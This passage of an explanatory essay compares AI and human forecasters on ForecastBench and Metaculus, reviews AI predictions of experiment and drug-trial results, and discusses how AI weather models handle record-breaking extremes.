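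Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, because nearly everyone wants to arrive safely and crashes are easy to count. It is less clear for bail, where deciding whether to release one defendant looks like a task, but a system that decides for a whole city also determines how many people wait in jail to prevent each missed court date. The city could keep that choice by setting the threshold publicly and letting the system apply it. Separating the goal from the forecast is harder when a council asks an AI system which crime programme would be best.

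## Whether AI forecasts events as well as the best people

For events a few weeks or months ahead, the best AI systems of late 2026 forecast about as well as the best people. Nobody has shown that the AI systems are clearly better, and forecasters still argue about how fair the comparisons are. The contests almost exclusively tested forecasts of events, not of causal effects.

### How an AI forecaster works

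Most AI forecasters are programs built around large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks whether a country's parliament will pass a pension reform by March. The program breaks this into smaller questions, such as how many votes the government has and when the session ends. It turns them into search queries, reads the news and official documents it finds, and discards anything outdated or irrelevant.

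The system then looks for a base rate, which is how often this kind of thing happens. If 14 of the last 20 such bills passed on time, 70% is a sensible starting point. The system adjusts that figure for anything unusual about the case, such as a coalition partner threatening to leave. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs some simple bots whose instructions include a similar step. The model has to note how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then describe one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

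A single run may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate, so developers combine several. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two approaches in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Elon Musk's company xAI gave its model search tools and averaged eight forecasts. The startup Cassi used different generations of models from one company, and had another model read their reasoning before settling on a number.

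*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that combines several forecasts into one probability. A model that read all the forecasts and chose the final probability did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The system worked better when a supervising model found the points on which the forecasts disagreed and ran new searches to settle them.

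Their system's last step moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50% and may be 60% when 85% would be right. The method, called Platt scaling, can be as simple as raising the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5, 70% becomes 78%, 30% becomes 22%, and 50% stays the same. Cassi skips this step because it finds current models already well calibrated.

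The main advantage of these systems is speed. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen and writes the newsletter Telling the Future thinks a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs. But AI forecasters still can't open some web pages, and they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

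### How backtests leak the answer

The quickest way to test an AI forecasting system is a backtest, in which developers ask it about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The developers get thousands of results at once and can rerun the same questions after every change to the system, which wouldn't work with human forecasters because they would remember the outcomes.

An AI tested on past events may already know what happened. A model trained in 2025 has probably read who won the 2024 US presidential election, and telling it to ignore this doesn't remove the knowledge. Search tools can also reveal the answer, because an article from before the election may have a later correction at the bottom or a list of newer headlines beside it. Alur and colleagues call this foreknowledge bias. They built a tool to detect it and also tested their system on prediction markets that were still open,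 where nobody could know the answer.

Even without a leak, developers who keep adjusting a system until it does well on old questions may fit it to chance patterns in those questions. The most convincing tests therefore use events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do.

### ForecastBench and the July 2026 finding

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute adds 500 yes-or-no questions to ForecastBench. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

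Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that superforecasters still predicted events better than AI models. The superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. If the trend continued, AI would match them around November 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system performed best. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. Failing to find a statistically significant difference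 is weaker evidence than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. Dataset questions suit AI because answering them well mostly involves looking up figures and working out base rates, while market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024. Today's systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how the two groups would compare on the same ones. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't seem to have published results by early December.

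Published scores from different dates also have to be compared with care. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, points out that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. The score fell because the institute's scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of market questions, which had become harder.

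### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's forecasting project, sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But its objections are specific enough to check. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with people whose performance was measured only once, two years earlier. Superforecasters in 2026 can use AI for their own research, so they may well be better than they were in 2024.

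Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each. The company normally assigns at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their answers as news arrives. In randomised experiments, Tetlock and Mellers found that teamwork improves accuracy, so the 2024 scores probably understate what superforecasters can do. The July finding is better described as parity with superforecasters working quickly and mostly alone.

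Another complaint is about the choice of questions. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data. Some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are much closer to dataset questions. Developers also know what kinds of dataset question to expect and can tune their systems for them. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, while clients often need a range of outcomes and an explanation. These differences are a good reason not to assume that parity extends to the clients' questions, but they don't show that people would forecast them better. Good Judgment says that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small.

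Good Judgment's most serious objection is that the leading systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It gave exactly the market price for 26 of 122 questions. The institute had reported this in 2025, but Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't examine whether the leading systems were doing something similar. Cassi's system does use the price: if its forecast is far from the market's, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

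A system can fairly use the market price, since anyone who wants the best probability should use all the available information. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. But a council wondering whether crime will rise next year has no market to consult. If a system does well mainly because it has access to a price, its score is a poor guide to how well it would forecast for the council.

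Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions. By the company's account, an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time. The test was a backtest on a single kind of decision, so it is at most weak evidence about AI forecasting in general.

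### Whether any system beats the price it sees

Dominus tested the copying objection more broadly by comparing 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench with market prices. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, even if all 527 sets were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would appear significantly more accurate by chance.

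The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Other people had singled out both before Dominus did the analysis, so it is reasonable to test each separately, and when tested that way both beat the market. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. The comparison also put the forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they received was ten days older. However, a system with web access could have looked up the newer price.

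The simpler models on ForecastBench did much worse. When they weren't given a market price, they scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than answering 50% every time. When they were given one, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting that price unchanged as their forecast.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still be useful. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, the market gives 60% and a forecaster gives 85%. The forecaster is further off, but the average of the two, 72.5%, is closer than either. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much combining forecasts with the market price improves on the price alone. Adding a typical model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% of its value, and newer models did no better than those from 2024. Adding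 the superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, though this figure comes from 23 people in one round.

Most of those models worked from a prompt, without the research tools that the best systems have. Systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more, but the evidence was fragile. Alur and colleagues' results also suggest that research helps. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, their system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. An AI forecaster's useful information may therefore come mainly from its searches, and a council that only asks a chatbot for a probability is unlikely to get the accuracy of a system that does research.

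Some AI developers have also made money by betting against market prices. An Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is hard to attribute to luck alone, but it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and we would need to know how other people using similar systems did before generalizing from it.

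### The Metaculus matches

Metaculus runs a fairer contest between people and AI. It chooses ten professional forecasters for their record on the platform, and they answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. In the spring 2026 match, the professionals had three days for each question and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half.

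Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the professionals. If an event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

so zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 70% and the bots 66%, the bots score about −5.9.

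| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points in the latest match. That lead is equivalent to the professionals giving a 70% chance to an event that happens and the bots giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was equivalent to 70% against 57%. If the two teams were now equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

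This is stronger evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because the human forecasts are recent and come from people who could consult each other. It also undermines part of Good Judgment's case. In July, the company cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had won every match "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, showed that most of their lead had disappeared.

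The professionals still do better individually. Four of them beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The bots also vary widely in quality. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so parity holds for a carefully chosen group of AI systems, not for AI forecasters in general.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone, with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. In the summer Cup, which ended in September, AI took first, second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

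This shows how cheap good forecasts have become, but it is weaker evidence than the matches. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot with so few questions. Telling the Future compares Cup results to exhibition games. The Cup also covers only four months, and a forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still have an edge on questions about the next several years. Capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them properly on those longer-range questions.

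### What parity says about the limits of prediction

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but it would also occur if AI were on its way to overtaking them. The bots improved too little between the spring and summer matches to show whether they are still catching up or have levelled off.

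Some signs suggest that forecasts could still improve. AI systems still lose accuracy to problems as basic as web pages they can't open. Alur and colleagues also found that combining an AI forecast with a market price was more accurate than the price alone, which implies that the market wasn't using all the available information. The gain from using it might still be too small to count as meaningful.

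Even a clear and lasting AI lead in Metaculus's matches might not refute the prediction, because the questions cover Tesla's sales and the price of petrol as well as elections and wars. AI could win overall without being any better than people at geopolitics.

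## Whether people or AI can predict what an intervention will cause

AI has roughly caught up with the best people at forecasting events, but a council considering a crime programme needs to know what the programme would change. Researchers test causal forecasts by asking people or models to predict the results of experiments they haven't seen. Randomised experiments are especially useful because they avoid confounding.

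### How well people predict experiments

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt lead the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies and invite people to predict the results. One study gave unconditional cash to people in Chicago, and another varied how often remote workers in Turkey went to the office. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Results were available for 66 of them.

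On average, the forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found. But the average forecast was still quite informative about how large an effect would be.

Exaggerated forecasts can lead to a bad decision even if they rank the options correctly. The crime programme in the first section was worth its cost only if it cut the risk of a crime rise by more than 5 percentage points. If forecasters predict a cut of 8 points and the true figure is 4, the council will pay for a programme that isn't worth it. An adviser who knew that such forecasts had usually been twice the actual effect could halve the forecast to 4 points and recommend against the programme. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking forecasts in this way and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

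Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, experts as a group were more accurate than non-experts, though no better at ranking the treatments. Confidence modestly predicted accuracy in that study, especially among non-experts. The newer result covers many more projects, so it probably deserves more weight.

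These findings weaken the case for relying on experience, but they mostly concern people who study interventions, not those who carry them out. A police chief who has run three crime programmes may know things that a criminologist doesn't, though the chief will rarely have had clear feedback on what the programmes achieved. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that some people were consistently more accurate than others across studies, which suggests that forecasting effects is partly a skill.

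### Language models and survey experiments

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compares how well experts and AI predicted the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The average forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Because this was only one experiment, it couldn't show whether GPT-4 would do as well on others.

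The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar led a much broader test, published in Nature in 2026 and described by Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical survey experiment, two groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate each group's answers and took the difference between the groups as its forecast of the effect.

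These forecasts were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the forecasts and the actual effects. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't fully explain the accuracy.

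But GPT-4 also exaggerated the effects, which a correlation doesn't show. If three messages change opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. The model would correctly identify the best message but be a poor guide to whether any of them was worth paying for.

GPT-4 predicted less accurately on 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions with the same aim at once, although it was about as good as the pooled experts there too. Predicting megastudy results is probably closer to what a council needs, since a council has to choose between rival ways of reaching one goal. Most of the survey experiments measured what people said shortly after reading something, which is much easier to study than whether a programme will cut burglaries over a year.

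### Vivalt's test on economics trials

Vivalt's November 2026 study of AI forecasts uses current models and covers a wider range of interventions, including tutoring, help for job seekers and savings schemes. Economists often register a plan of what they will do and measure before they run a trial. Vivalt looked for registered studies whose results first became public in 2026 and found 39 suitable papers, all but two of them randomised.

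Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into forecasting questions and GPT-6 Astra checked them, without seeing the results. For example, a question might be how much a pricing change in an online shop would affect the chance that a visitor buys something. Most of the 14,103 questions had no clear answer in the finished papers. Vivalt matched questions to results, converted the effects to standard deviations (SD) and removed poor matches, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

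Vivalt took several steps to prevent the models from knowing the answers:

- Each model forecast only papers released after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers that came out from May onwards.
- The models couldn't search the web.
- Vivalt dropped any paper if some of its findings had already appeared elsewhere, for example in a seminar abstract or a news story.
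- The models had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the 39 papers, but did recognise some results from papers that Vivalt had already excluded.

GPT-6 Astra's median error on the May sample was 0.053 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens about half the time, such as crime rising in a town, this is an error of about 2.6 percentage points. Vivalt compared the model's forecasts with a simple rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers.

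| Measure of error | GPT-6 Astra | Average of other papers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 0.053 SD | 0.082 SD | 35% |
| Average error | 0.098 SD | 0.122 SD | 20% |
| Mean squared error | 0.0213 | 0.0348 | 39% |

The last row comes from (0.0348 − 0.0213) ÷ 0.0348 = 0.39. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so the 39% partly reflects that the model avoided some very large ones. Part of the remaining error comes from the trials, because a trial gives only an estimate of the true effect. Vivalt could adjust for this on 538 of the questions, where the model's mean squared error was 55% lower than the simple rule's.

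The simple rule is a weak benchmark because it makes the same forecast for a cash grant as for a text message. A better one would use earlier trials of the same intervention. Vivalt tried this with an older collection of studies, predicting each from the others on the same intervention and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times GPT-6 Astra's, but the effects in those studies were also larger. After Vivalt rescaled the effects to a similar size, the error fell to 0.035, and the difference from GPT-6 Astra was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116).

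No people answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether AI predicts these effects better than people do. Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, a forecast only has to be more accurate than what the decision-maker would otherwise have believed. That is a fair standard, and people's tendency to exaggerate effects suggests that AI could meet it, but finding out would require comparing AI and human forecasts directly. People already on the prediction platform could take part.

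GPT-6 Astra forecast a few papers badly, and they account for much of its error. But its mean squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper is left out, and it still beats the simple rule when the papers it forecast best are removed. The 862 questions are less evidence than they seem, because they come from only 21 papers, and three papers whose plans included results from a pilot study supplied 611 of the questions. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, so these three don't dominate the result, and the model's advantage is about the same without them.

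The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the range was wider, so the width of the range was a useful guide to a prediction's reliability. This is encouraging, because greater confidence among the human forecasters tended to signal less accurate forecasts.

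The study provides less evidence about harmful interventions, because few of the trials found negative effects. A model could do well on this sample and still fail to predict that a well-meant programme would make things worse.

### Hiding the drug from the model

A model can predict trial results well with little information about the treatments. For example, if new drugs for a disease usually beat a placebo by about 15 points, a model that predicts 15 points every time will look accurate, but it can't help a doctor choose between two drugs.

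Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested whether models use knowledge of a treatment when they predict its effect. The data came from 7,207 registered trials, mostly of drugs. Each model predicted the difference in results between the treated group and a comparison group twice, once with full information and once without the treatment's name or description. Both times, it was given the disease, the kind of patients and the outcome being measured. If hiding the drug makes no difference, the model wasn't using any knowledge of what that drug does.

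The main test used 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows how much of the squared error each model removed, compared with always predicting the average effect.

| Model | Drug hidden | Drug shown | Gain from knowing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
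| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

The last column shows the share of the remaining error that the model removes when given the drug's identity. Claude Sonnet 5 leaves 54% of the error without this information and 43% with it, so the gain is 1 − 0.43 ÷ 0.54 = 0.20. The statistical model did worse with the drug's identity, although its 21% would have looked respectable in an ordinary accuracy test. The gains for the two smaller language models were too small to distinguish clearly from zero.

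Koyun also swapped the descriptions of the treated and comparison groups. Claude Sonnet 5 then reversed the direction of its forecast 86% of the time, as it should, while the statistical model did so only 7% of the time. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one, such as a hay fever medicine in a heart trial, made Claude's forecasts worse than hiding the drug did. Both results suggest Claude was using knowledge about the treatments.

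The gain of 0.20 may understate that knowledge, because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the drug. With the treatment hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 still guessed the right class of drug 45% of the time, against 2% by chance. But Claude Sonnet 5 may also have remembered some published results, and none of the trials in the main test was recent enough to rule this out. Koyun could check only Llama, on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Its gain there was 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.12. That range is too wide to show whether remembered results contributed to the gain in the main test.

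Claude Sonnet 5 was also overconfident. The ranges it expected to contain the result 90% of the time did so only 70% of the time, so the good calibration in Vivalt's study may not hold for other models or in other fields.

Vivalt's models may also have based their forecasts partly on the effects typical of each kind of study. Someone could check this by repeating the test with the intervention removed from each plan. If the models did nearly as well without it, a council could use their forecasts to set realistic expectations but not to choose between programmes.

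### Conditional questions and replayed games

A council can also ask an AI forecaster how likely crime is to rise if it adopts a programme, and how likely if it doesn't. Companies already offer conditional forecasts like these, but there is little evidence that they are good. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago, the models seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question is. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters. The experts wouldn't guess how AI compares with the average person.

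Even a perfect conditional forecast could mislead the council, because towns that adopt a programme may already be in trouble. The council could get around this by asking the AI for many narrower forecasts, such as the chance of a crime rise in a troubled town with a new police chief, with and without the programme. Ten yes-or-no facts about a town give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI could handle them fairly easily. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

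This is the same kind of adjustment statisticians make, and it goes wrong in the same way if the AI picks the wrong facts. The AI also needs accurate forecasts for all the combinations, including some that may never have occurred.

In a computer game, unlike in real life, researchers can see what happens both with and without an intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on it. Then they change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury or making it a republic, and let the game continue. They can compare the forecasts with what happens, and can also continue the original game to see what happens without the change.

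All nine models in the pilot showed a small gain on the researchers' measure of how they handled these changes. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score hardly moved (0.165 against 0.169), which suggests that conditional wording alone didn't make its forecasts less accurate.

But the models weren't very good at the game's ordinary event forecasts. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, when answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Most were much older than today's best models. (Wars and changes of government can also break the trends in these games, a problem that *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examines.)

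Lee and colleagues describe the tests of interventions as demonstrations. A single replay can also mislead, because chance events in the game may go differently the second time. The researchers suggest replaying each game many times to approximate the true probability. But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so the game can't show whether AI would foresee burglars moving to another street.

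Researchers can also rerun machine-learning experiments with one change. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual changes in score (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea it ranks highest from many would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

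All five models underestimated the size of the changes, whereas GPT-4 had exaggerated the effects in survey experiments. No single correction therefore works for every AI forecast, and someone has to check whether forecasts in the field concerned tend to overestimate or underestimate effects.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The models in Vivalt's test couldn't influence the trials, which were already over. But a forecast can change the outcome when people act on it, as the hospital model in the first section did when doctors withheld radiotherapy from patients it predicted would die soon.

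Suppose a town will have a 60% chance of a crime rise if it does nothing. It sends out extra patrols in proportion to the published forecast, and every 10 points of forecast risk leads to enough patrols to cut the actual risk by 5 points. The chance of a crime rise is then

0.60 − 0.5 × forecast.

If the forecaster says 60%, the patrols reduce the risk to 30%, so the forecast looks much too high. If the forecaster learns from this and says 30% the next year, the town sends fewer patrols and the risk is 45%. The only forecast that matches the actual risk is 40%, because 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40.

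Here, a less accurate forecast is more useful. A forecaster who says 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), while one who says 60% scores 0.30, worse than someone who always says 50%. But the town has less crime with the second forecaster, who also correctly described what would happen if nobody acted. If the town rewarded forecasters for their Brier scores, it would reward the less helpful warning.

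Some forecasts make themselves come true. If a trusted forecaster gives a bank a 5% chance of collapse, customers may leave their money in it, and 5% may be about right. If the forecaster says 90%, customers may rush to withdraw their money, and 90% may be right too. Both forecasts would be well calibrated, so a good track record can't show which one the forecaster should have published.

A forecaster can help by making a separate forecast for each action. For example, the forecaster could tell the town that the risk is 60% with no extra patrols and 30% with a full set. Both forecasts can remain accurate whichever option the town chooses, unless burglars also see them and change their behavior. The town can check only one forecast in any year, but a group of similar towns could test both by choosing at random which towns send out extra patrols.

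### From planned experiments to one-off decisions

A registered trial is unusually easy to forecast in some ways because its plan states exactly what the researchers will do, to whom, what they will measure and when. Vivalt found that models tended to forecast studies with longer descriptions more accurately, although other differences between the studies might explain this. A council that asks an AI whether "more youth work" will cut crime gives it much less information. The council could first write its own plan, specifying how many youth workers it would hire, where they would work, and how it would otherwise spend the money.

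Trials also measure average effects on many people, while a council may care about one outcome in one town. Even if a forecast correctly says that a programme will cut the risk of a crime rise from 60% to 50%, there is still an even chance that crime in the town will rise. And a small trial may not show what would happen if everyone got the intervention. Job training might help 100 people partly by letting them take jobs that others would have got, and that benefit would shrink if the whole town had the training.

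Changes to the rules of a website are closer to one-off decisions. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied five changes to a feature of the Chinese social network Weibo that lets users add corrections to posts, such as starting to pay users for approved corrections. Forecasters predicted whether activity would be above, below or about the same as earlier trends implied. GPT-6 Astra was right on 67% of the 40 questions, compared with an average of 50% for 12 people and about 33% for random guessing. The other three AI models scored between 39% and 53%.

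This is one of the few tests in which people and a current model answered the same questions about real policies, but it is weak evidence of causal skill. Something else may have changed on Weibo at the same time, and Fan and colleagues don't claim that the new rules caused the changes in activity. All five rule changes also took place before GPT-6 Astra's training data ended, so it could have read about what followed. The models were much less useful for predicting timing. When they helped set up simulations of daily activity, the correlation with actual activity was between −0.10 and 0.16.

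Choosing the option with the best forecast creates a further problem, because that forecast is often too high. Suppose ten programmes would each improve an outcome by 0.05 SD, and the forecasts are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 SD. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 0.20 SD on average, so a council that picks that programme will typically get only about a quarter of the forecast improvement. Shrinking the forecasts towards the average effect of similar programmes reduces this error.

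Decisions such as going to war or redesigning a school system may have no similar programmes from which to take an average. Researchers also can't randomly assign countries to fight wars, so they have no set of results to test a forecaster against. An AI may still help by pointing out consequences the government has missed, but its record on savings schemes and tutoring is little reason to trust its probabilities for these decisions.

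## Whether forecasts hold up in conditions unlike the past

A forecaster's record is a reasonable guide when new cases resemble old ones. But people often have to make their biggest decisions in conditions no forecaster has seen before. In those conditions, the record's usefulness depends on what has changed.

### Three ways conditions can change

Sometimes only the inputs are new, as when a town has more burglaries than any town on record but patrols still deter burglars as before. Sometimes the causal relations change, for example because burglars take up online fraud, which patrols don't deter. Sometimes the outcome has never happened before, such as one theft that empties every bank account in town.

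A formula can work on new inputs if the pattern it learned continues beyond the data. The bail formula described earlier, which adds 5 points for each missed court date, works for three or four missed dates but would give a defendant with 16 a risk of 105%. A model built on known causes, such as the laws of physics, is more likely to work in new conditions because those laws still apply on the hottest day a town has ever had.

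If the causal relations change, a formula fitted to old cases is unreliable until somebody collects new data. A person may hear about the change, or notice that events aren't going as expected, as the fire captain did when the room stayed hot. But noticing that something is wrong is easier than making a better forecast, as the crews at the burning oil tank found.

Unprecedented outcomes are hardest to predict for forecasters who rely on past frequencies, because the frequency is zero. Someone who reasons from causes can still estimate a probability. A language model can too, in principle, because its training text includes explanations as well as statistics.

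### AI weather models and unseen storms

Weather is a good test of new inputs and new outcomes, because researchers can check thousands of forecasts within days. It can't test changed relations in the same way, since the physics doesn't change. Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather, so they might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in those decades.

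Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For another version, they removed every moment with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above from the training data. Both versions then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

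The version trained on the full data forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though it somewhat underestimated their strength. In the other version's forecasts, storms almost stopped strengthening once they reached the limit of its training data, and storms already past that limit weakened. It predicted that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would be a Category 3 storm and gave no indication that the forecast might be wrong. A third version, trained with the same amount of data removed at random, did about as well as the full one, so the smaller quantity of data didn't cause the errors.

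All these versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather. A weather service that checked only average accuracy would therefore have had no reason to distrust the one that couldn't forecast the worst storms.

The model did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from its training data. A version trained without strong cyclones in the western Pacific still forecast several there, and for 3 of 13 storms it matched the version trained on all the data. It had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low air pressure, but they have different causes, and training on them didn't help.

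Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, call this kind of learning from other places translocation, as distinct from extrapolation, which is learning about strong events from weaker ones. Their example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The area around the city got 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most it had received in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two of three AI models forecast more than 50 mm, and the third forecast less than 33 mm. The training data included similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that had brought as much rain, and the two successful models had probably learned from them. Retraining the models without those storms would have tested this more directly, but it was too expensive.

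A council facing its first wave of some crime is in a similar position to Dubai if other towns have already had one. Those towns' experience may be more useful than the council's own records, provided the crime has the same causes.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that three AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records were broken, and by how much. Two papers from October 2026 reply that the comparison was unfair because those models were trained to give a single figure, the average of the possible outcomes.

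Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 38°C, 40°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast of the average is 40°C, which is below the record even though there is a one-in-three chance of breaking it. If researchers look only at days that broke records, even a perfect forecast of the average will seem too low.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares AI systems with a leading physics-based system, all of which produce many possible forecasts for the same day. Between 39% and 45% of record-breaking hot temperatures were higher than all of the physics-based system's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced this share for the physics-based system to about the same level, but the AI systems still had better Brier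 scores for extreme heat.

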